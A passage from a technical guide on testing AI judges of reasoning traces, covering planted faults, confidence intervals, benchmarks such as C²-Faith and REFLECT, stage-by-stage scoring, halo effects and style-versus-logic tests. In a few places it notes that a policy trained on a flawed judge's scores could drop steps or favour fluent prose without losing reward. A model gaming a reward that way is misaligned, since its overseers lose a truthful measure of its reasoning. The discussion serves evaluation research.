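The graders differed in ways the averages don't show. When the correction was missing, GPT-6 Sol lowered its mark from 92% to 77%, well beyond its usual variation of about 2 points, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 98% with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all eight versions 100%, including one with invented data. The other six graders gave that version zero, but the rubric has a special rule for invented data.

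The rubric may also explain some of the small drops. It has 26 items worth a total of 108 points, so losing every point on an average item lowers the score by only about 4% of the total. A judge can detect a serious fault and still barely lower the score if the rubric gives that fault little weight.

A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a human grader gave a flawed proof 1 point, while GPT-5 Mini gave it the maximum of 7 in all 16 attempts. With a different prompt template, its average was 2.94. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar problem in essay marking, where each judge had its own consistent bias, and repeated runs made the score more precise without removing that bias. Judges can also give the same verdict for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) found that judges repeated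 their verdicts more than 99% of the time, but for some counting tasks they repeated their justifications only about 19% of the time.

### When a threshold matters

If a developer keeps only the traces that score at least 7, the level of the scores matters as well as their order. A judge that gives sound traces 6 and damaged ones 5 orders every pair correctly and throws everything away. The usual measure is

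mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − reference score|

Leaving out the absolute value gives the bias, which shows whether the judge is too harsh or too generous.

Alexander also compared the graders' marks with those of teaching assistants on 56 student projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but its marks were on average 41 points too low out of 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a slightly lower correlation, 0.69, and a mean absolute error of 14. Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for ranking the projects, if only slightly, and a very poor one for deciding who passes at a fixed mark. (Someone could correct a constant bias by adding points, but would need reference marks to know how many.)

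Measuring absolute error requires trustworthy reference scores, which artefacts with planted faults seldom have. The average error can also be small even when most of the large errors fall near the pass threshold actually used, so the tester should count wrong passes and wrong fails at that threshold as well.

### How many pairs

Suppose a judge orders 80% of pairs correctly. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with that result. For an observed share p on n pairs, its 95% limits are

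[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Pairs | Ordered correctly | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

A test with 20 pairs may not show whether the judge is nearly useless or excellent. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 gives a lower confidence limit of only 84%. The same formula works for detection and false alarm rates, each with its own n. It does not work directly when ties earn half credit. In that case, the tester can use a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the pairs at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies.

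The pairs also have to be independent. Ten damaged copies of one trace provide less information than one damaged copy of each of ten traces, because a judge that performs poorly on the subject of that one trace may miss all ten faults. Wang and colleagues addressed this by resampling whole solutions instead of single steps.

McNemar's test compares two judges on the same pairs, using only the pairs where one judge was right and the other wrong. If judge A alone was right on 15 pairs and judge B alone on 5, two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

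### Choosing the pass mark first

A judge that orders 70% of pairs correctly in the long run will get at least 16 of 20 right about 24% of the time. If a tester tries three such judges and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 80% is about 56%. A tester who reports only the best result and counts 80% as a pass would therefore pass a 70% judge more than half the time. Choosing among several statistics or cut-offs after seeing the scores also makes a pass by chance more likely.

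The tester should therefore write down the pass mark before the test, along with the prompt, the number of runs, how ties will be treated and the rule for excluding items. The pass mark should preferably apply to the lower end of the confidence interval, rather than to the observed share correct. For example, if the lower limit must be at least 75%, the judge needs at least 84 correct out of 100, or 19 out of 20.

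The criteria for success have to be worded exactly. *LLM Judges as Raters* registered its criteria in advance but did not specify on how many of its four scoring instruments a judge had to beat the benchmark. The best judge beat it on one and lost on three. The paper disclosed that this could be read as a success or a failure and counted it as a failure, which seems right, but a less scrupulous researcher could have reported a success.

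### C²-Faith: three judges and 450 solutions

*C²-Faith*, which Mittal and Arike published in March 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters. They took 450 maths solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. In one version of each solution, a language model replaced a step from the middle with a plausible but illogical one. The researchers made four more versions by randomly removing 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the middle steps.

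In the simplest task, the judge saw the steps up to and including the replaced one and had to decide whether that step followed from the earlier ones. The researchers then repeated the task with the original step to measure false alarms. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms | Difference (J × 100) | Share in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
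| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 | 83% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 | 86% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 catches the most faults but ranks last on J, which also counts false alarms. Its lead over o4-mini in faults caught is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.09). On J, o4-mini has a solid lead, but the order of the other two models is less certain. Their scores differ by 6 points, which could be chance, since each J has a margin of error of nearly 5 points if the errors are independent.

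If one step in ten were faulty, about half of o4-mini's flags would be right, compared with only about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

Locating the fault was harder. Here the judge saw the whole solution and had to name the first step that did not follow, or report that there was none.

| Judge | Reported a fault | Named the right step | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
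| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

When the judges reported a fault, they placed it within two steps of the correct location 76% to 81% of the time and, on average, too early.

Long traces make false alarms more likely because they contain more sound steps that the judge could wrongly flag. A judge that wrongly flagged 4% of steps, independently of one another, would flag 41% of sound 13-step solutions. But some of these alarms may be partly due to the test's design. The prompts that Mittal and Arike print have a slot for the steps but not for the maths problem, so a correct step that uses a fact from the problem could look unsupported.

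In the last task, the judges rated the completeness of the shortened solutions from 0 to 4, where 3 means most but not all relevant steps are present and 2 means several important ones are missing.

| Middle steps removed | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
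| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

Every judge's average score falls as more steps are removed, but too little. Even with 70% of the steps removed, the averages stay near 3. The judges are also poor at identifying which solutions were damaged most within a given level of removal. At 70%, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores is 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

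The 70% removal is less drastic than it sounds because it applies only to the middle of the solution. A 13-step solution loses 6 steps and keeps 7, which a judge could defensibly call "most" of them. Random removal may also take out steps that a reader could easily fill in.

The reference scores are a more serious weakness. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the three judges, produced them with access to the original solution and the removed steps. Mittal and Arike argue that this did not favour GPT-4.1 much, because o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level. However, GPT-4.1 had a lower absolute error than o4-mini at 10% and 70%. No human scored the shortened solutions, so the evidence that the judges' scores are too high depends on reference scores from a single model.

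The detection results do not have that problem, but they are limited to mathematics and to one prompt per task. They also depend on the type of edit. The best judge, o4-mini, caught 95% of swapped operators and 81% of moderate rewordings, so a set with more rewordings would have lowered its score. The judges are also old. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.1 belongs to a family introduced in 2024.

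### Newer judges

The closest tests of newer judges use natural mistakes in harder mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. *Hard2Verify* tested two of the *C²-Faith* judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Based on the published averages, GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of faulty steps and o4-mini about 52%, with false alarm rates of 2% to 3%. J was 12 points for GPT-4.1 and 50 for o4-mini, compared with 71 and 82 on *C²-Faith*. o4-mini scored higher on both tests, but both judges scored much lower on *Hard2Verify*, which used harder problems, a different prompt and natural errors.

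Wang and colleagues later ran models from 2026 on the same solutions. Two other studies tested verdicts on whole proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 888 university-level proofs labelled by experts, and *FaithSieve* (2026) used 350 olympiad proofs. Some of the rates below are calculated from other published figures.

| Test | Judge | Faults caught | False alarms | Difference |
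|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 67.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 10.1% | 52.4 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 9.7% | 46.8 |
| Whole proofs, Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 21.1% | 52.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 48.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 34.3 |
| Whole olympiad proofs, *FaithSieve* | GPT-5.4 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 74.4 |

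All of these differences are smaller than o4-mini's 81.6 on *C²-Faith*. This doesn't mean the newer models are worse judges, because the mathematics here is much harder and Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI checker had given inconsistent verdicts. The strong models in the table fail in very different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof and most of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid ones.

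Judges also still detect faults more often than they locate them. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues counted the rejection of an invalid proof only if the judge also identified the error and explained it properly.

Judges also struggle to detect missing steps outside mathematics. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on decisions under written rules, such as whether a contract or policy covers a case. They had to distinguish traces that stated all the required grounds from traces that did not. GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 70% overall, but only 53% among traces with the correct decision, where guessing gets 50%. The best of 17 existing judges and scoring models reached 58% on those traces. The labels came from an automatic process that agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time, so even an ideal judge would probably score below 100%.

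Some judges identify an omission but do not penalise it. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 often named the detail missing from a definition but still accepted the definition.

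## Testing each stage of deliberation separately

A judge can do well on average while ignoring a whole stage of deliberation. Suppose a test has equal numbers of matched pairs for six stages, and a judge ranks 90% of the pairs correctly for five of them. For the sixth, finding options, it always gives the sound trace and the damaged copy the same score, which counts as 50%. It scores (5 × 90% + 50%) ÷ 6 overall, or about 83%. If only one pair in twenty concerned options, it would score 88%. Neither figure shows that the judge would accept advice that leaves out the best option, or that a policy trained on its scores could stop looking for options without its score falling.

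### Choosing a list of stages

The tester first needs a list of stages, and there is no standard one. *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), a one-page card from the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group, lists six requirements on which people rate a decision before they make it. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, summarise earlier literature as seven steps. The two lists largely overlap, though some of the matches below are loose.

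| Stage | Six requirements | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Appropriate frame | Identify the problem |
| Gathering evidence | Relevant and reliable information | Collect information |
| Finding options | Creative alternatives | Identify the alternatives |
| Weighing them | Clear values and trade-offs; sound reasoning | Weigh the evidence |
| Choosing | Commitment to action | Choose from the alternatives |
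| Revising | (none) | Evaluate the results |

The step missing from the table is "implement action", which comes between choosing and evaluating.

Political scientists use a different list, the Discourse Quality Index, to score speeches in public debates. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026) describes its six dimensions: participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect for groups, counterarguments, and constructive politics. Giving reasons and answering counterarguments are part of weighing. Most of the other dimensions concern how people treat one another, and none covers the search for evidence or options.

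The six stages in the first column are a working compromise. The first five appear in some form in both decision lists. The sixth, revising, means changing an earlier step when new evidence or a check contradicts it. It replaces carrying out the decision and evaluating the results, because many traces end before either happens.

The boundaries between stages are not sharp. If the only question in a trace is "should the town close the bridge?", the omission of a weight limit could count as a fault in framing or in finding options. The tester has to settle such cases in the rubric before running the judge.

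### The damage-by-score table

The tester damages one stage, asks the judge to score every stage, and repeats this for each stage. The results go in a table with a row for each damaged stage and a column for each stage's score. Each cell holds the average score of the damaged copies minus the average score of the sound traces. The figures on the diagonal, where the judge scores the stage that the tester damaged, should be clearly negative. The rest should be close to zero, unless the fault legitimately affects a later stage.

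The wording of the rubric determines whether a fault in one stage should lower the score for a later stage. The misreading trace recommends doing nothing, which follows from its own wrong figures. Its score for choosing should stay the same if the criterion is whether the choice follows from the trace's own comparison, but should fall if the criterion is whether the choice is the best one given what the town reported. The tester should therefore mark in advance which scores may fall.

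The bridge set already has a fault in gathering evidence (the misreading trace) and one in finding options (the closure trace). Two more copies add faults in weighing and choosing:

- **Weighing:** the trace multiplies 0.5% by 200 million and gets 10 million instead of 1 million. The weight limit now seems to cost 11 million, so the trace recommends closure.
- **Choosing:** every figure is right, but the trace recommends closure even though its own totals favour the weight limit.

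A trace with a framing fault could look for the measure that is cheapest to put in place, and so recommend doing nothing. Testing revision needs a longer sound trace, because the original has nothing to revise. Suppose a second inspection report arrives halfway through and raises the estimated risk to 6%. Doing nothing now costs 12 million and a weight limit costs 1 + 3 = 4 million, while closure still costs 3 million. The sound trace switches to closure, while the damaged copy mentions the inspection but keeps the weight limit.

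The table below covers only four stages to keep it small. The figures are invented averages over many problems like the bridge, on a 10-point scale. Each average varies by about 0.3 between repeat runs. The judge uses the rubric to score whether the choice is the best one given the town's information, so the scores in the last column may fall in every row.

| Damaged stage | Evidence score | Options score | Weighing score | Choosing score |
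|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | −4.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −3.5 |
| Finding options | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Weighing | −2.4 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| Choosing | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −4.2 |

This judge fails to detect missing options. When the trace left out the weight limit, the options score fell by only 0.3, no more than the noise. The choosing score also hardly moved, though it should have fallen because closure costs the town 1 million more than necessary.

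The judge also shows a halo effect: a fault in one stage moves the scores for others. The arithmetic slip lowered the scores for evidence and options by more than 2 points each, although the trace used the town's figures correctly and considered all three options. On average, these two undamaged stages lost half as much as the damaged one. The halo may do little harm if the score is used only to filter out bad traces, since the judge still detected a real fault. But a developer who used the stage scores to decide what to fix would waste effort on evidence gathering.

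By contrast, the misreading legitimately lowers the choosing score by 3.5, because the trace now recommends an option that costs the town twice as much as the best one.

An average over the four stages would fall by 1.95, 0.15, 2.95 and 1.15 points for the four kinds of damage. The mean drop of 1.55 points seems adequate but hides the blind spot, where the average falls by only 0.15. The halo even makes the judge look better, because without it the drop for the weighing fault would be about 1.8 points instead of 2.95.

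A full table has 36 cells, 30 of them off the diagonal. If each of those 30 has a 5% chance of a false finding, one or two will look like halo effects even when the judge has none. The tester should retest any surprising cell with new pairs.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) built an early version of this test for text in general. It used 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one of 11 aspects of quality, and had people check the edits and their expected effects. Even GPT-4 confused the aspects with one another. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) grouped damaging edits by the ability they affected, such as reasoning or factual accuracy, and added edits that should leave the score unchanged. The bridge table would also benefit from a row for harmless edits, because every cell in it should be near zero.

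### Criteria that collapse into one another

Concern about halo effects comes from research on human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces it to Thorndike in 1920 and gives it as the reason for having judges score one criterion at a time.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's scores on different criteria can be almost interchangeable. They had four judges compare chat answers with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They told the judges not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation was still above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

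They also tested whether each judge's overall verdict followed from its own criterion scores, by fitting

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + error

and a version with squares and products of the scores. The share of variation that the better equation could not explain was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without. These judges are old, and the answers were chat responses instead of long reasoning traces. But the result is a warning for anyone who asks a judge for stage scores and a separate overall score. A good damage-by-score table would not vouch for the overall score, which may depend on something else. It is safer to calculate the overall score from the stage scores, or to add it to the table as another column.

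High correlations can occur without a halo effect, because a strong model may be better at everything. *LLM Judges as Raters*, which studied essays, tried to remove the part of the correlation that comes from real differences in ability, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers calibrated the scores. The same human raters had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 in one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 in another. In the preregistered comparison, the judges showed more halo than the human baseline. In a later comparison on two sets of essays, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. The damage-by-score table does not need this correction for ability, because the tester made the edit and knows that the other stages did not change.

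Scoring one criterion at a time may not remove the halo effect, since the judge still reads the whole trace and can notice the fault. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models did not.

Scores on different criteria don't always correlate so strongly. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored each turn of an AI agent's work on goal alignment, efficiency, use of information, and checking of results. The rubric described what each score level would look like for the particular task. Over 13,641 attempts, correlations between the four criteria ranged from 0.49 to 0.67. The detailed rubric may have helped to separate them, but the judge and the tasks were also different, so we can't tell the cause from this comparison.

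### REFLECT: faults in research agents

REFLECT, the benchmark in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), tests judges of research agents, which search for sources, reason about them and write long reports with citations. Each pair in the benchmark consists of an agent's original work and a copy in which a language model put one fault into a single step or passage. Two annotators then checked that the fault was present in the copy, absent from the original, and the only major change. Of the 472 pairs, 140 have faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in the final report.

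Fourteen judges scored each version separately. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure. The table gives the success rates of four judges when they read the whole trace or report.

| Fault (number of pairs) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | | | | |
| Searches go in circles (29) | 41% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
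| Reflection finds no gaps and changes nothing (40) | 40% | 15% | 30% | 58% |
| **Evidence use** | | | | |
| Evidence left out or invented (71) | 34% | 21% | 20% | 38% |
| **Tool use** | | | | |
| Wrong tool (11) | 91% | 82% | 64% | 36% |
| Wrong or incomplete request, or irrelevant results (67) | 55% | 49% | 60% | 28% |
| Claim that the sources do not support (54) | 37% | 52% | 46% | 24% |
| **Final report** | | | | |
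| Incomplete or off topic (58) | 40% | 29% | 40% | 43% |
| False or unsupported claims, bad citations (83) | 34% | 37% | 52% | 43% |
| Poor writing (30) | 37% | 27% | 43% | 43% |
| Incoherent (29) | 48% | 48% | 55% | 66% |

The best overall rates among all fourteen judges were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 53% of the tool-use pairs but only 19% of the reasoning pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 27% of the tool-use pairs and 46% of the reasoning pairs. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the stage, and a single average would hide this.

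The rates would be higher if ties earned half credit. Qwen3-32B got 0% on reasoning, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time, so half credit would raise its rate to about 50%.

Some of the faults are also very small. One edit to a report changes "admits" to "admit", and another swaps two citation numbers. A judge that rates a long report from 1 to 5 could reasonably give the original and the edited version the same score. The failures on poor writing are therefore less worrying than those on invented evidence.

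The rubric may also explain some of the failures. In the printed prompt, the criteria for a whole reasoning trace are coherence, agreement with the evidence, density of information, and synthesis. An invented finding makes a trace less accurate but adds concrete detail, so a judge that missed the invention could raise the score for density. REFLECT reports whether the average across the criteria fell but not which criteria changed, so readers cannot tell how often this happened.

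Judges did better when they scored only the edited step, with the earlier steps as context. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24% to 55%. Scoring a single step helped most with local faults such as repeated searches, while shallow reflection and drifting off topic were easier to detect from the whole trace or report. These gains overstate what a developer would see in use, because the test gave the judge only the edited step to score. A developer's judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm at each one.

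Asking judges for separate scores on a rubric helped more with reports than with reasoning. When judges scored single passages of a report, the rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 23% to 57%. When they scored single reasoning steps, the rubric made no difference to Gemini and lowered Qwen3-32B from 34% to 21%. The researchers suggest that tracking several dimensions at once is too hard for weaker judges.

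Judges also did worse when they had to pick the original from a group with four to seven damaged versions, especially for reasoning and tool use. Some drop is inevitable because the original has to beat every damaged version, so a judge that misses one fault can fail the whole group even if it detects all the others.

REFLECT is of little use for testing the stages of finding options and choosing between them, because research reports seldom end in a decision. A tester who needs a judge of decisions will have to build the rows for those stages separately.

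### Which stage scores do experts support?

For natural traces, the tester can compare stage scores with those of experts. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this for the planning of chemistry experiments. Ten AI agents each had five rounds of simulated experiments to work out which of 20 reaction mechanisms was at work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored 1,200 traces from 0 to 2 on four steps:

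- **Belief update:** does the list of plausible mechanisms match the latest results?
- **Hypothesis discrimination:** does the agent identify how those mechanisms differ?
- **Experiment design:** does the proposed experiment test that difference?
- **Predictive reasoning:** does the agent predict what each mechanism would produce?

Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the traces on the last two steps, without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives Spearman correlations, first for the average scores of the ten agents and then for single traces.

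| Step and level | Expert 1 and judges | Expert 2 and judges | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning, agents | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Predictive reasoning, traces | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Experiment design, agents | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Experiment design, traces | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The experts supported the judges' scores for predictive reasoning quite consistently, but their support for the design scores was weaker. The correlation for designs was 0.58, and with only ten agents its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.88. On single traces, the experts agreed with each other about designs more than either agreed with the judges, so a vague criterion is probably not the only cause of the disagreement.

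The design score still predicted success better, with a correlation of 0.92 with how often the agents identified the right mechanism, compared with 0.74 for predictive reasoning. Strong agents may just write more convincing plans, though, and the judges never saw how informative the experiments were. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the agents to follow the four steps explicitly, the average prediction score rose for all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and every interval for the change included zero.

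Natural traces also left gaps in the test. Nearly all the agents did well on belief update, so there was little variation for testing the judges. None of the 48 expert-scored traces written by other models got a 0 for design from both judges, so the study provides very little evidence on whether the judges would recognise a bad experiment. A tester could fill that gap by planting a fault, such as replacing a good experiment with one that gives the same result under every remaining mechanism.

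In his bachelor's thesis at Delft, Liu compared AI judges with human coders on 200 contributions to UK House of Commons debates about public safety. He used three dimensions of the Discourse Quality Index. Before coding began, he excluded the other three, such as participation, which is a property of a whole debate more than of one speech. Four models scored each contribution five times, and the median became the ensemble's score.

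His main statistic was Gwet's AC1, which corrects agreement for chance in a different way from Cohen's kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Two humans, AC1 | Ensemble and lead coder, AC1 | Two humans, kappa | Ensemble and lead coder, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

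Liu concludes that the ensemble could score justification and respect on its own, but that people should review its scores for counterarguments. He blames the wording of the codebook for the weak result. The lead coder gave the top mark for counterarguments to 47.5% of contributions, and the second coder gave it to 1%. They disagreed about whether a speaker who reframes an opposing view has answered it. The ensemble took the stricter reading and agreed more closely with the second coder (AC1 of 0.76).

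The results for the other two dimensions are less reassuring than AC1 suggests. About 90% of contributions received the middle mark for respect, so coders could agree most of the time without being able to pick out the unusual speeches, which is why kappa is low. Liu had registered kappa as his main measure but changed to AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates. That is a fair reason, but a judge of reasoning has to detect the unusual cases. The thesis shows that the ensemble can roughly replace a second human coder on this material, but it is much weaker evidence that either the ensemble or a human coder can tell a good speech from a bad one.

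Given the disagreement over counterarguments, the tester could run a quick check before building the damage-by-score table by asking two people which of two traces has the worse fault at a given stage. If they cannot agree, the tester should rewrite the criterion before testing the judge on it.

### Combining the stage scores

Ranking, filtering and training usually require a single number, so the stage scores have to be combined. If they are averaged, good work in five stages can hide a fatal fault in the sixth. In this invented example, one trace is plain but adequate throughout, and the other is a polished version of the closure trace, in which the judge has noticed the missing option.

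| Trace | Framing | Evidence | Options | Weighing | Choosing | Revising | Average | Minimum | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, recommends the weight limit | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Polished, never considers the weight limit | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.7 | 1 | 9 |

The average ranks the worse advice first. With six equally weighted stages, a complete failure in one lowers the total by at most a sixth, so a trace with five perfect scores and a zero still averages 8.3 out of 10. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, explains that a simple weighted sum gives false credit because it treats the criteria as independent when some are prerequisites for others. For example, a careful comparison of options is worth much less if the best option is missing from it.

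Taking the minimum solves this problem and matches the rule on Strategic Decisions Group's card that the weakest link determines the quality of the decision. But the minimum is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of sound stages, independently of one another, it will fail 26% of sound six-stage traces. If all six stages deserve the same score and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution, the minimum will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations too low. The tester can reduce this bias by averaging several runs for each stage before taking the minimum.

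Taking the minimum also treats every badly done stage as equally harmful, although the harm depends on the decision. If the weight limit cut the risk only to 1.5%, leaving it out would not harm the town.

Scoring a trace only on its last stage avoids penalising it for mistakes it later repairs. Most of the errors in the correct physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied were harmless, often because the model had repaired them. But the last stage can look excellent when an earlier fault has gone unnoticed, as in the polished trace. So this method works only if the judge checks the final recommendation against the original question and evidence, which amounts to judging the whole trace again.

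A compromise is to let one score act as a gate. Wu and colleagues calculate the score for each turn of an agent's work as

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

with every score between 0 and 1. A turn that pursues an irrelevant goal gets zero, however efficient it is. They then average over all turns, which brings back some of the original problem. If an agent scores 0.7 on 19 turns and 0 on one disastrous turn, its average is 0.665, above the pass mark of 0.60. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this with a separate score for the result, which must reach 0.75 and drops to zero after a severe safety violation. They defend the plain average on the grounds that they keep the scores for every turn, and that alternatives such as giving later turns more weight worked no better on their data.

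For decisions like the bridge, a reasonable rule would set a minimum score for each stage whose failure could change the recommendation, then average the stage scores of the traces that pass. The damage-by-score table shows where such a minimum would work. The invented judge from the earlier table lowered the options score by only 0.3 when the weight limit was missing, so the closure trace would pass under a minimum score for options or any other way of combining that judge's scores.

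## Separating sound reasoning from fluent writing and lucky outcomes

A judge can rank every pair of traces correctly without assessing the reasoning. If each pair has one trace from a strong model and one from a weak model, the weak model's trace will often have worse reasoning, worse writing and a worse outcome. A judge that scored only the writing, or only the outcome, would then pass the test. To rule this out, the tester has to vary the reasoning, the writing and the outcome separately.

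### Crossing logic with style

For style, the tester writes four versions of each trace: sound reasoning in plain prose, the same reasoning in fluent prose, and unsound reasoning in each of the two styles. All four have the same length. For the bridge, the unsound reasoning could be the misreading trace, which takes the 2% risk of collapse for 0.2%. One step of the sound trace might look like this, at 16 words in each style:

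- **Plain:** "Risk is 2%. A collapse costs 200 million. So doing nothing costs 4 million on average."
- **Fluent:** "Given a 2% risk of a 200-million collapse, doing nothing costs an average of 4 million."

The judge has to meet two requirements, which apply equally to process reward models. Its score should not change when only the wording changes, and it should drop clearly when only the logic changes. The tester can measure both with simple averages:

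style effect = ½ × [(sound fluent − sound plain) + (unsound fluent − unsound plain)]

logic effect = ½ × [(sound plain − unsound plain) + (sound fluent − unsound fluent)]

The table gives invented average scores out of 10 for three judges.

| Judge | Sound, plain | Sound, fluent | Unsound, plain | Unsound, fluent | Style effect | Logic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
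| B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Judge A meets both requirements. Judge B could get a perfect result on ordinary matched pairs, because it scores the sound trace higher than the unsound one whenever both have the same style. But it gives 7 to unsound reasoning in fluent prose and 6 to sound reasoning in plain prose. If a developer used its scores as a reward, better prose would raise a policy's reward twice as much as better logic. Judge C catches the fault in plain prose but almost misses it in fluent prose. Its average logic effect of 2.3 doesn't show this, so the tester should also report the four differences separately.

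To check the "no change" requirement, the tester should choose a margin in advance, say 0.3 points, and require the whole 95% interval for the style effect to lie within that distance of zero. A statistically non-significant effect is not enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. If the effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval extends about 0.2 points either side of the measured effect with 100 problems. With 20 problems it extends 0.44 points, so the judge could not pass even if the measured effect were zero.

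The rewriting also has to preserve the content. A program can check that the figures and length match, but it will not detect a change from "cuts the risk to 0.5%" to "keeps the bridge safe", which is a stronger claim and a false one. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), a model judged which of two abstracts made stronger claims and agreed with the majority of human raters in 88.4% of comparisons. A tester could ask a model the same question about the plain and fluent versions and discard any pair where one version's claims are clearly stronger.

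Keeping answers the same length removes only one of the surface features that may sway a judge. *BiasScope* (2026) lists preferences for long answers, detailed explanations and complex solutions separately, so the fluent version also should not add explanation or use a more elaborate method. Length needs its own test, such as the padding used by KC. The version of this padding for agents adds worthless steps to the trace.

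A judge can misgrade a solution for reasons other than its style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 human maths solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least 2 points and rewrote each in a standard format, keeping its logic. The judge was still wrong by at least 2 points on 64 of them, so standardising the writing before judging would have fixed few of these errors.

### When the reasoning misleads the judge

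In April 2026, Tu, Ni and Bi tested whether ten judges did better when they could read the reasoning behind an answer, in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They took 500 questions from each of two factual question sets and two maths sets, and had a model write a chain of reasoning and an answer to each question. The judge saw the question and answer, with or without the reasoning, and replied "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

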